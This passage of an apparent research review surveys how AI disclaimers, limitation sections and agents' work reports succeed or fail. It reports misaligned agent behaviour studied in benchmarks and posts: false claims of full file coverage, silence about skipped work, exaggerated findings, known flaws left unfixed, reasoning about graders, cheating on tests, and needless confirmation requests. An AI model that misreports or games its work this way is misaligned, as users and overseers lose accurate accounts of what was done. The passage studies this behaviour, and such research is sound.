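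Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, checked more directly whether disclaimers accompany harmful advice. They described ten eye problems to each model five times and judged which of its 50 answers could harm a patient. DeepSeek R1's disclaimers had almost no relationship to harm. Its answers were potentially harmful 32% of the time on the five problems where it always added a disclaimer, and 40% of the time on the four where it never did. For example, all five of its answers about sudden double vision were potentially harmful and none had a disclaimer, while all five about dry eye had a disclaimer and none was potentially harmful.

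ChatGPT-4o gave harmful answers slightly more often on the problems where it used disclaimers less often. All five of its answers about a scratched cornea were potentially harmful, and none carried a disclaimer. Ten problems are too few to establish an inverse relationship, but the disclaimers clearly did not indicate which answers were dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with images. Besides the text questions, they gave the models five difficult cases with spinal scans. On the three that depended on the scans alone, the average diagnostic score was 1.70 out of 4, whereas 88.4% of the recommendations in the text answers were accurate. Yet only 28% of answers to the image cases had a disclaimer or advice to see a doctor. ChatGPT 5 Plus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 included one in at least 84% of their text answers but none of their image answers. Zhang and colleagues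 suspect that safety training has concentrated on text. A simpler possible explanation is that some of the cases asked for a radiology report, which doesn't usually include advice to see a doctor.

Even an uninformative disclaimer may be worth keeping. Reis and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional. Losing disclaimers may also matter more for images. GPT-4 Turbo added them to 34% of its answers about mammograms overall, but to 52% of its answers about the most suspicious mammograms, where a mistake would harm the patient most.

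Commercial motives could explain part of the decline in disclaimers. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, O'Donnell quotes MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who suggests companies may be dropping disclaimers to win users' trust. Improved accuracy is another possible reason, since Sharma and colleagues found that models that read images more accurately added fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). But this correlation is across models, so it doesn't help a user decide which of a single model's answers to doubt.

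Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapted disclaimers could do more than the old general warning, and models already adapt their referrals to some extent. In the study by Reis and colleagues, 34% of the patients' questions were of low urgency, but these questions accounted for only 7% of the answers that told someone to seek help urgently. Ordinary advice to see a doctor varied much less with urgency, as most models gave it even for minor complaints. Models also adapt to the reader. In *Curbside Chatbots*, they recommended a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers but in 66% of answers to clinicians.

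Even an appropriate referral describes the patient's condition rather than the weaknesses in the model's answer. To pass the specificity test, a model would have to write something like "I can't tell from this one slice whether the disc is pressing on the nerve". None of these studies counted such statements.

### Finding the weakness that matters most

A model has to find the most important weakness before it can name it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, built a benchmark called LimitGen to test this on research papers. To make half of the benchmark's 2,000 examples, they used GPT-4o to plant weaknesses in 500 papers on language processing, for instance by deleting a comparison with established methods or swapping in an unsuitable dataset. Human annotators then confirmed that each change had created the most serious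 problem in that part of the paper.

There are 11 kinds of planted weakness, which fall into four areas:

- Methodology: poor data or an unsuitable method.
- Experimental design: too few comparison methods, too few or unsuitable datasets, or no test of what each component contributes.
- Analysis of results: too few measures of performance or too little analysis of failures.
- Literature: a narrow selection of earlier work, irrelevant citations or inaccurate descriptions of other methods.

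The models had an easier task than someone writing a limitations section from scratch. They were given the area to look at and could list three weaknesses, and they succeeded if any of the three was of the right kind.

| System | Planted weaknesses found | Found with related papers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| People | 86.0% | not tested |
| Several cooperating agents (GPT-4o mini) | 68.1% | 77.9% |
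| GPT-4o | 52.0% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.1% | 53.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.7% | 48.1% |

Related papers helped GPT-4o and the agents most. This suggests that they had missed some weaknesses, such as the absence of a standard comparison, that only someone who knows the field would notice. Even with related papers, the agents missed more than a fifth of the planted weaknesses.

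The models were also vaguer than people. Xu and colleagues rated how closely and specifically each answer described the planted problem, from 0 for a miss to 5. Excluding misses, GPT-4o averaged about 2.6 and people about 4.1. A model might write that the evaluation is limited, while a person would name the missing comparison.

The other 1,000 examples are real submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, with the weaknesses their reviewers listed. When the models' lists were compared with the reviewers', about 15% of all the distinct points appeared on both. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how much two reviewers' lists overlap. Human experts also rated the models' points, giving GPT-4o's 3.49 out of 5 for importance but 2.84 for soundness. Giving the model related papers raised its soundness score to 3.97.

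Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, say that a model given a single prompt tends to give stock criticisms, such as dataset bias or poor generalization, or to repeat what the paper's authors already admit. They tried to avoid this by dividing the task among several agents. One extracts the limitations that authors mention in passing. Another looks for unstated flaws in the method, such as a sample too small to support the conclusion. A third writes as a peer reviewer, a fourth compares the paper with related work, and a final agent merges the lists.

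The test used papers from NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, and measured how many of the limitations named by authors or reviewers the system recovered. With GPT-4o mini, the share rose from 49.4% for a single prompt to 64.9% for four agents. With the smaller Llama 3 8B, it rose from 62.0% to 66.5% for three agents, and adding more agents lowered the share.

Coverage rewards long lists and counts a trivial limitation as much as a fatal one. When the agents revised their lists after feedback, Llama's coverage fell from 66.5% to 53.8%, but the share of its points that matched a known limitation rose from 36.6% to 44.8%. The shorter list might be better for a reader who will act on only two or three caveats. Coverage can't settle that, because it doesn't measure whether a list includes the most serious weakness.

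The models scored here all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better. GPT-5.6-luna found all four planted flaws in the code audit described earlier, although finding a security flaw in code differs from noticing a missing experiment. Criticizing someone else's paper also differs from writing a caveat on one's own work. An agent has a record of what it skipped, which should make gaps in its own work easier to find, but it may still leave a fatal limitation out of its report.

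### Limitation sections by scientists

Human authors do not set a high standard for disclosing limitations. Al Azher and colleagues cite a survey by Ioannidis in which only 17% of articles in leading journals mentioned limitations in the main text, and another survey in which 27% of biomedical papers had no discussion of limitations, so 73% had at least some. The 17% and 73% figures are so far apart that they must reflect different samples or definitions, and neither measures whether the stated limitations were the important ones.

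It is harder to measure whether a caveat is specific than whether it is present. According to Al Azher and colleagues, some authors give generic or irrelevant limitations, and others admit minor weaknesses while avoiding deeper ones, partly because they fear that reviewers will reject the paper. Their data fit this description. The NeurIPS papers stated six or seven limitations each on average, and the reviewers' comments added another ten to twelve. Some of those added points may be trivial or mistaken, but it seems unlikely that authors had named everything that mattered.

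Language models learn from papers like these, so a model that imitates them well could write a limitations section that is accurate, specific and typical of its field but omits the flaw that undermines the result. A benchmark that treated authors' own lists of limitations as the complete answer would give that section a high score, which is a good reason to include reviewers' criticisms or to plant the flaw.

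## What AI agents report when their work is incomplete

An agent that has skipped part of a task can admit it, leave it out of the report, or claim to have finished. Researchers can tell which it did by comparing the report with the record of the agent's actions. Smyth and colleagues did this with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks in which they planted defects for agents to find.

| Task | Files to review | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
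|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores full card numbers and returns them |
| Review of cloud infrastructure | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks permission for the first account only |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
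| Planning a software team's next work period | 519 | 3 | A nightly backup reports success while it is failing |

Before the test, the researchers confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect, and that it stopped doing so once they removed the defect.

### Comparing reports with the files agents opened

Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if a tool, such as a search or a read command, showed the agent at least one line that appeared in no other file. Running a command on a file did not count by itself, so GPT-5.6-terra got no credit for the 85 modules that it compiled but never read. However, an agent could get credit for a long file after reading almost none of it.

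Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each report with the list of opened files and sorted the incomplete reviews into three groups. In an explicit overclaim, the agent says it read everything. In an omission, it leaves out the gap without making a false claim, and in an admission, it discloses the gap. All the agents, including those that omitted the gap, had been asked in the task instructions to describe how they had scoped their review.

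Twelve models each did every task 20 times, except Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews. Of the 1,140 runs, 67.9% were incomplete.

| Result | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Claimed full coverage falsely | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |

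Some of the false claims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. In the security audit, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files, wrote "I read the full service source", and missed all four defects. Most of the false claims came from agents that had left more than a small part of the material unread. Agents that had read less than a tenth of it claimed full coverage about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

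Models also differed in how they misled the user. Claude Opus 5 admitted the gap in 41% of its incomplete reviews and made a false claim in the other 59%. Grok-4.6 made false claims in only 10% of its incomplete reviews, but said nothing about the gap in 66%. A test that counted only false statements would rank Grok far above Opus, although Opus admitted its gaps more often.

Smyth and colleagues had the judge assess every incomplete run eight times. It gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of the runs, and when its verdicts differed, they were mostly split between overclaim and omission. This consistency doesn't prove that the verdicts were right, but the more important fact, which files the agent opened, comes directly from the log rather than from the judge.

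The overall rates are harder to generalize. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. The 67.9% figure therefore applies to long, demanding reviews, and an agent asked to check three files would presumably do much better.

### Why runs that admitted gaps missed the most defects

Agents that admitted a gap missed a larger share of the planted defects than any other group.

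| Result | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Did not mention the gap | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Claimed full coverage falsely | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Admitted the gap | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Admissions were concentrated in the proof review, whose defects were generally harder to find. This difference in tasks may help explain the pattern, which looks like substitution, as if agents worked less when they planned to admit that their work was incomplete.

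An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that an incomplete run misses 85% of the defects in the proof review and 45% in the other tasks, whether or not the agent admits the gap. Suppose also that the proof review supplies 80% of the defects facing the agents that admit gaps, but only 30% of those facing the agents that overclaim. The two groups then miss

admitting: 0.80 × 85% + 0.20 × 45% = 77%

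overclaiming: 0.30 × 85% + 0.70 × 45% = 57%

The mix of tasks alone could therefore produce a difference about as large as the real one. Even a comparison within the proof review would not settle the question, because an agent that has read very little may be more willing to admit it. The amount left unread would then explain both the admission and the missed defects. Only a comparison like Gomez's, between agents with and without a way to report problems, could show whether being able to admit a gap reduces effort.

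Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Unread files therefore lead to missed defects, and a user who doesn't know the files went unread can't correct for this.

A model can read a file without checking it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model just one faulty proof, it sometimes certified the proof and replaced the wrong step with the correct one when describing it. It seems to have recognized a familiar argument and described that instead of the text it was given. A list of unread files wouldn't reveal this kind of failure.

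An honest admission of incomplete work does not always direct the user to what was missed. Fable 5 opened 85 of the 100 infrastructure files and reported that it had only searched the monitoring files for particular problems, such as open network access. It missed the disabled fraud alarm, which was in the monitoring folder, so a user who followed up on the admission would have looked in the right place. In a release check, Opus 5 reported reading about 100 files in full and searching the remaining 120 or so for particular patterns. It missed two of the four defects, both in files it had read in full, so a user who finished the review by reading the other files would not have found them.

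### More readers, fewer admissions

In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents report more honestly when they have help. They ran six Claude and GPT models on the same tasks, telling them to use subagents (other AI agents that each do part of the work) in 600 runs and not to use them in another 600.

| | No subagents | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
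| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Incomplete reviews with a false claim or no mention of the gap | 80.7% | 93.8% |

With subagents, the number of reports that misled by a false claim or by silence fell from about 276 to 183 across all 600 reviews, because far fewer reviews had a gap. The number of reports that admitted a gap also fell, from about 66 to 12. For users, these counts matter more than the last row, which might suggest that subagents made the reports less honest.

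The agents did more of the work but almost never disclosed what was still missing. One possible reason is that the main agent has a record of what it assigned to each subagent but not of what the subagent opened. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgment that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. If this is the reason, telling the main agent to be candid might not help much, because it would first have to find out what its subagents had skipped.

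### Flaws that agents find and leave in place

Some gaps are as simple as an unread file, but in research the gap may be an experiment that nobody ran or a comparison that doesn't support the conclusion. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied such gaps in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* by giving agents 100 tasks based mostly on open questions from published science. Eight combinations of a model and its surrounding software each attempted all 100 tasks, for 800 runs in all. The agents planned a study, searched the literature, ran experiments, analyzed the results, wrote a paper and reviewed it.

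A judging agent based on Claude Opus 5 inspected the logs, code, data and paper from every run. It sorted the failures it found into 45 patterns, and a run could show several.

| Pattern | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found a severe flaw during review but did not fix it before delivery | 660 | 82.5% |
| Exaggerated findings and concealed negative results | 625 | 78.1% |
| Omitted limitations that invalidate the findings | 498 | 62.2% |
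| Acknowledged contrary evidence but ignored it in the conclusion | 486 | 60.8% |

In one run, the agent tested whether a simple, interpretable model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load better than a neural network. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything, so beating it doesn't show that the simple model is good. The network's R², the share of the variation in the data that a model explains, was 0.076, and the agent itself noted that values above 0.6 are typical.

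In the review at the end of its paper, the agent wrote that the comparison model was "almost certainly broken" and that the main finding was "therefore uninterpretable". According to Fei and colleagues, a one-line change would have been enough to retrain the network or to add a basic forecast for comparison. The agent did neither, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure.

Claude Opus 4.8 did something similar in a chemistry task about two mirror-image forms of a molecule. It reported a "robust" energy difference of about 2.0 kilocalories per mole, compared with exactly zero in a control. The conclusion left out three problems noted in the review: the control had to come out at zero because of how the agent had set it up; individual energies varied by about 9 kilocalories per mole, several times the reported difference; and one repetition showed a difference in the opposite direction.

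These are clear cases of agents disclosing flaws without fixing them, but the instructions probably contributed to the 82.5%. They required every paper to have a limitations section and a closing review that named the single weakest point. They also told agents to hedge the conclusion if the evidence was weak, but did not tell them to fix what the review found. An agent could follow the review instructions, leave a severe flaw in place, and count toward the 82.5%. The chemistry agent did worse, because it also failed to hedge.

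The judging method may also have raised the rates. Fei and colleagues asked the judge for 25 to 40 distinct problems in a typical run, and an automatic check rejected analyses that found too few problems overall or fewer than three about the review stage. They also told the judge to count naming a flaw without correcting it as a problem. That rule is sensible, but a judge with a quota may count marginal cases.

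To test the judge, three experts labeled 50 of the runs. Fei and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two raters always agree. Kappa between the judge and the experts was 0.75 for individual patterns and 0.83 for the four broad causes behind them, compared with 0.85 among the experts. Agreement was good on average, but Fei and colleagues give no separate figure for flaws that agents found and left in place. They are less confident in the group that includes this pattern, because it requires judging the agent's reasoning as well as its files. Even if a quarter of the 660 cases were mistaken, the pattern would remain in 62% of runs.

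A low rate of this pattern may only mean that a model noticed fewer flaws. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest rate, at 60 of its 100 runs, while the other models ranged from 82 to 92. But it also omitted critical limitations most often (79 runs) and exaggerated most often (88), and the judge called its review superficial in 54 runs, compared with 18 for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini fits this explanation less well, because its reviews were superficial in 60 runs but it still had unrepaired flaws in 87.

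Fei and colleagues did not count the severe flaws that agents found and fixed. The 82.5% is the share of runs in which at least one flaw remained, so a run where the agent fixed nine flaws and left a tenth counts the same as a run where it fixed none. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often agents leave a disclosed flaw unrepaired.

### Limitation lists that miss the fatal problem

An agent can also write a careful list of limitations that omits the most important one. In one task, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ranked the barriers that keep small businesses from adopting digital technology. The agent had built a model of adoption and set the weight of each barrier by hand. A lack of skills ranked first mainly because the agent had given it the largest weight.

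The paper listed five limitations, but not this one. It also described a robustness test in which the agent varied its own weights by up to 40% and found that skills stayed in first place 68% of the time. The test only measures how sensitive the ranking is to numbers the agent had made up, though it can look like evidence about businesses.

Fei and colleagues count a second fatal omission. The agent never disclosed that it was answering a different question from the published study behind the task, which measured how accurately a model predicted the outcome. This criticism seems harsh, because the benchmark withholds the published results and the agent may not have known what the study measured. The first omission alone undermines the ranking, and the agent could have noticed it without outside information.

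In another run, the agent miscalculated statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. It reported 23%, where the standard method gives roughly 8 to 14%. Its review called this calculation the paper's strongest contribution. The weakest point it named was an interpretation that the paper had already hedged. In a third run, the field for the weakest point still contained the placeholder "To be filled in Stage F after re-reading report.md."

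All three papers had a limitations section or at least a field for one criticism, so a check only for the presence of caveats might have passed them.

### Work reports in ordinary software projects

Researchers set the tasks in both benchmarks, but Yang and colleagues studied ordinary development work, using SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between programmers and coding agents in public software projects. They sampled 435 work reports and compared the claims in each with the agent's earlier actions. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported, and 100 of those had more than one.

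That figure is close to the 35.9% of OverclaimBench runs with an explicit overclaim, but this is probably a coincidence. Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim about the work, such as a wrong number of files, while OverclaimBench concerns only claims about coverage. Neither figure includes agents that simply fail to mention a gap. The developers in SWE-chat also chose to publish their logs, so their reports may not be typical.

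Yang and colleagues separately collected 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But the user was waiting for the changes in a different place, so the job wasn't finished. The agent had in fact passed the tests and uploaded the changes, which made its report more convincing.

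Another agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin "should start normally". When the user tried it, it hung. The agent had hedged with "should" but hadn't said that it had never tried the plugin with the real program. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting that the test with the stand-in succeeded and that startup in the real program still needs to be checked. The user would then have known what to test next.

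In 286 cases in which users had challenged a claim, the follow-up took a mean of 4.29 further user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were lower, at 3 messages and 5.57 minutes, but one in ten cases took more than 32 minutes. These figures leave out the time users spent reading, testing or writing their next message. Some of the recorded time went to repairs and work the agent had omitted, and part of that would have been necessary even after an honest report. An accurate disclosure would mainly have saved the user from having to discover the problem.

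Users also expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages during these exchanges, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction may have been with the broken software rather than the agent's report. All of these figures cover only problems that users noticed and agents conceded. False claims that nobody noticed took no follow-up time but may have done more harm.

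Much of the information needed to correct the reports existed before the agents delivered them. Yang and colleagues built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the record of the agent's earlier work. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when it was simply asked whether it could find any. An agent could run a similar comparison on its own draft, though checking its own claims might be less reliable.

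### When a documented limitation counts as settled

The most direct description of a caveat replacing work comes from one researcher's experience. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult tasks that ran for a long time without supervision. The agents often stopped early and presented unfinished work as complete. When an AI reviewer pointed out that something was missing, they would reply that it was future work, that it was a "documented limitation" and so did not need fixing, or that there was no time, though often there was no time limit.

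According to Greenblatt, AI reviewers often accepted these excuses. Similarly, Griffin found that auditors in some conditions were less likely to require a correction once the client had added a disclosure. The agents responded much more readily when a human user merely hinted that something needed doing.

Some of the agents' reports included a limitations section that mentioned the missing parts, but the wording usually hid that the agent had skipped them. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could handle several operations without waiting for each to finish. The agent added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. A reader could take that for a design decision, but the agent hadn't made the change Greenblatt wanted.

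Greenblatt found that strongly telling agents to fix problems instead of documenting them partly worked. Agents would also usually admit that they hadn't finished when asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions. If this holds more widely, a follow-up question could be an easy way to get an honest account of whether the work is complete. OverclaimBench can't show whether it does, because Smyth and colleagues deliberately avoided asking questions after the agents had submitted their reports.

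These observations are detailed but include no counts, and according to Redwood Research's post, such hard, unsupervised tasks make the problems more common or easier to see. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behavior would become much less of a problem within a year. The OverclaimBench results for Opus 5 suggest that the problem persisted in later models, though the tasks differ too much to measure progress.

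### Developers' own tests of work reports

AI companies now test for some of this behavior. According to Smyth and colleagues, the system cards (safety documents published with a release) for Anthropic's Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehavior found in coding work. If such scores count only false statements, they would miss silence about unfinished work, which was Grok-4.6's usual way of misleading users in OverclaimBench.

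Newer models may also behave better than those in the benchmark. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags covered much more than how the models reported their work, so the result doesn't show that Astra discloses more of its unfinished work.

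### Concealment compared with disclosure without repair

Agents that left files unread concealed this about four times as often as they disclosed it. Of the 774 incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench, 622 falsely claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap, and 152 admitted it. In those 152, the agents disclosed the gap but did not fix it, though they could have kept reading, since all the files fitted into the context windows of the proprietary models.

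In the research tasks, the most common failure was disclosure without repair. Agents left a known flaw in place in 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%) and omitted a critical limitation in 498. These counts add up to 1,158, so at least 358 runs (45%) had both failures. The building forecast paper comes close to having both, because the agent described a flaw in its review that someone who read only the abstract would not learn about.

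The two benchmarks' results may differ partly because of what the instructions asked for. An agent asked how it scoped a review can falsely claim that it read everything, whereas one told to name the weakest point of its paper has to name something, and describing a real flaw is often the easiest way to comply. Training may also matter if it rewards reports that look finished. If these explanations are right, requiring a caveat would lead agents to disclose some of the gaps they would otherwise hide, but it wouldn't lead them to do more of the work.

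Researchers could test this by giving agents the same research tasks under three sets of instructions. One group would not be asked to review its work, a second would have to name the weakest point in its work, and a third would have to name it and then either fix it or withdraw the conclusion that depends on it. If the second group disclosed more flaws than the first but fixed no more, the review would have improved the report but not the research. If it fixed fewer, the caveats would have replaced work that the agents would otherwise have done.

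## How training and grading reward disclosure, concealment or finished work

Whether an agent finishes a task, admits a gap or hides it may depend on which of these scored best during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader can be a person, a program that runs tests or another language model. A grader that mistakes a false "Done" for finished work will encourage false reports. But if the grader gives a lot of credit for admitting gaps, agents may learn to stop early and say so.

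### An illustrative model of the rewards

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. An agent can respond to a task in three ways:

- It works on the task, which costs *k* and succeeds with chance *p*. Finished work earns 1. If the attempt fails, the agent admits it and earns *a*.
- It admits at once that it hasn't done the work, and earns *a*.
- It conceals the gap. This earns 1 unless the grader catches it, which happens with chance *q* and costs the agent *L*.

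The cost *k* stands for anything in training that makes long work less attractive, such as a penalty for length or the risk of hitting a time limit. On average, the agent earns

working: *p* + (1 − *p*)*a* − *k*

admitting at once: *a*

concealing: (1 − *q*) − *qL* = 1 − *q*(1 + *L*)

Working beats admitting immediately if *p* + (1 − *p*)*a* − *k* > *a*, which simplifies to *k* < *p*(1 − *a*). Admitting beats concealing if *a* > 1 − *q*(1 + *L*). The reward for an admission therefore has to be low enough that the agent still does the work, but high enough that it doesn't conceal.

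Suppose that *p* = 0.6, *k* = 0.3, *L* = 1 and *q* = 0.3. The agent will work only if *a* is below 0.5, and will admit failure only if *a* is above 0.4. If the grader catches only 20% of concealed gaps (*q* = 0.2), the agent will admit failure only if *a* is above 0.6, so no value of *a* achieves both.

| Chance of being caught (*q*) | Reward for admitting (*a*) | Work, then admit any failure | Admit at once | Conceal at once |
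|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | **0.48** | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.54 | **0.60** | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.45 | **0.60** |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | **0.65** | 0.60 |

The agent doesn't have to do this arithmetic, because training reinforces whatever behavior earns more reward on average. If *q* is 0.3 and *a* is below 0.4, the agent still does best by trying, but it then hides its failures.

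A suitable *a* exists only if *q*(1 + *L*) is greater than *k*/*p*, which is 0.5 here. A harsher penalty can make up for weak detection. With *q* at 0.2, raising *L* from 1 to 2 makes values of *a* between 0.4 and 0.5 suitable again. The range also depends on the task. If the chance of success falls to 0.3, *k*/*p* rises to 1, and any positive reward for admitting makes it better to give up at once. A grader that uses one value of *a* for every task will therefore set the wrong reward for some of them. The model also leaves out false accusations, which would make a harsh penalty hurt honest agents.

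A grader that can see effort can avoid this problem by rewarding an admission of failure only after a real attempt. Suppose *q* is still 0.2, but the grader gives 0.8 for admitting failure after real work and nothing for admitting it at once. Working then earns 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.62, slightly more than the 0.60 from concealing.

This works only if the grader can recognize a token attempt. An agent that puts 0.05 of effort into a token attempt and receives a reward of 0.8 nets 0.75, more than it would by working properly. To prevent this, the least effort the grader accepts has to be more than 0.18. In the 40-file review, a grader could check the log and withhold the reward for the admission if the agent stopped at file 25 with plenty of time left. The log would help less if the agent opened every file but barely looked at any of them.

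### What graders reward in practice

Real graders may give a lower score to a cautious answer even when it contains the same information. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated job interviews in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*. They wrote two answers to each of 100 interview questions, one confident and one with hedges such as "I think" or "it seems". They chose hedges that would not suggest a lack of knowledge and checked that the content stayed the same.

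Seven language models then scored answers to ten random questions on a five-point scale and decided whether the candidate should advance. The researchers ran this 20 times for each model and style. Hedged answers averaged 2.610, about 20% below the 3.276 average for confident ones, and every model preferred the confident version. The 25.6% in the paper's abstract seems to use the hedged score as the base.

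The models' feedback also included complaints about missing detail in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones. Kharchenko and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that style, not detail, drove the scores. The difference might also mean that graders sometimes mistake a hedge for missing content. Attempts to reduce the bias helped with some models, but others stayed biased or became more so.

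These hedges carried no information, so a grader had no good reason to mark them up or down. The experiment can't show how the graders would treat a specific disclosure such as "I did not open the 15 files in the billing folder". It also concerned job candidates, and a grader used to train a model may have better instructions. But a grader biased against hedges would teach a model to drop them, including the useful ones.

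Scoring rules can have the same effect without any bias against cautious wording. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) notes that some datasets reward a confident guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. In the model above, *a* and *L* are both zero.

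OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 says that models may learn to trick fallible graders, even when the models' own reasoning shows uncertainty, because successful tricks earn a high reward. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 reasoned in 48% of samples about how the task would be graded and what would earn a reward or a penalty. Apollo, which tests models for deception, also found that stating the goal more strongly raised the rate of deception in one test from 3.4% to 21%. That fits OpenAI's explanation, since a stronger goal makes apparent success seem more valuable, but Apollo tested a finished system, so its results can't show which rewards produced the behavior.

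The way a grader treats cheating can greatly change a model's result. The Decoder reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tests. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured in human working time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

Some grading schemes could err in the other direction by rewarding unnecessary caveats. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria that each carry points. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that such tests can reward longer answers, because each addition is another chance to satisfy a criterion. A standard warning could earn points this way if the rubric includes a criterion for one.

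To counter this, OpenAI subtracts points for length. On HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, an answer loses 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, which lowered its score from 57.2 to 51.8. GPT-6 Astra's averaged 3,185, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. The adjustment discourages padding, but it penalizes a precise statement of what is missing as much as a stock warning of the same length. OpenAI does not say how much of the extra text was caveats, so these figures don't show that models have learned to add caveats for points.

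Developers also train models to add fewer caveats. OpenAI says it adjusted GPT-5.5's training on cybersecurity requests to reduce "overly caveated responses", and it found GPT-6 Astra less likely to add excessive caveats to harmless requests. A grader that can't distinguish a stock warning from a disclosure about whether the work is complete could discourage both.

### Rewarding admission on impossible tasks

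When OpenAI trained GPT-5, it gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some coding tasks required network access that the agent didn't have. For other tasks, OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or removed an image that the user was asking about. Earlier models had often invented an answer in such cases.

In the illustrative model, impossible tasks largely avoid the conflict. If *p* is zero, there is no finished work to lose, so the grader can raise *a* until admitting beats concealing. The difficulty is what the agent learns about tasks that are hard but possible. An agent that mistakes a 30% chance of success for zero may give up and describe an obstacle it could have overcome.

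The results were much better than those of o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model.

| Test | Deceptive answers, o3 | Deceptive answers, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

GPT-5 was less deceptive with 10 of the 11 kinds of coding obstacle. On questions that nobody could properly answer, the models' rate of correctly declining rose more modestly, from 44% to 53%. OpenAI also used a monitor to check the models' chains of thought (the reasoning they write before answering) in typical conversations. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's answers and 2.1% of GPT-5's.

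The three tests in the table closely resemble the training tasks, so improvement on them is weak evidence of improvement on other kinds of unfinished work. The two models also differ in many ways besides this training. OpenAI's figures cover honesty and don't show whether GPT-5 also gave up more often on tasks it could have finished.

Later models did not improve steadily. For the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI added tests for two deceptive habits it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. One was requesting unnecessary confirmations, which can look like caution while it delays the work. Apollo gave the models an impossible programming task, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex, according to OpenAI. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of this kind.

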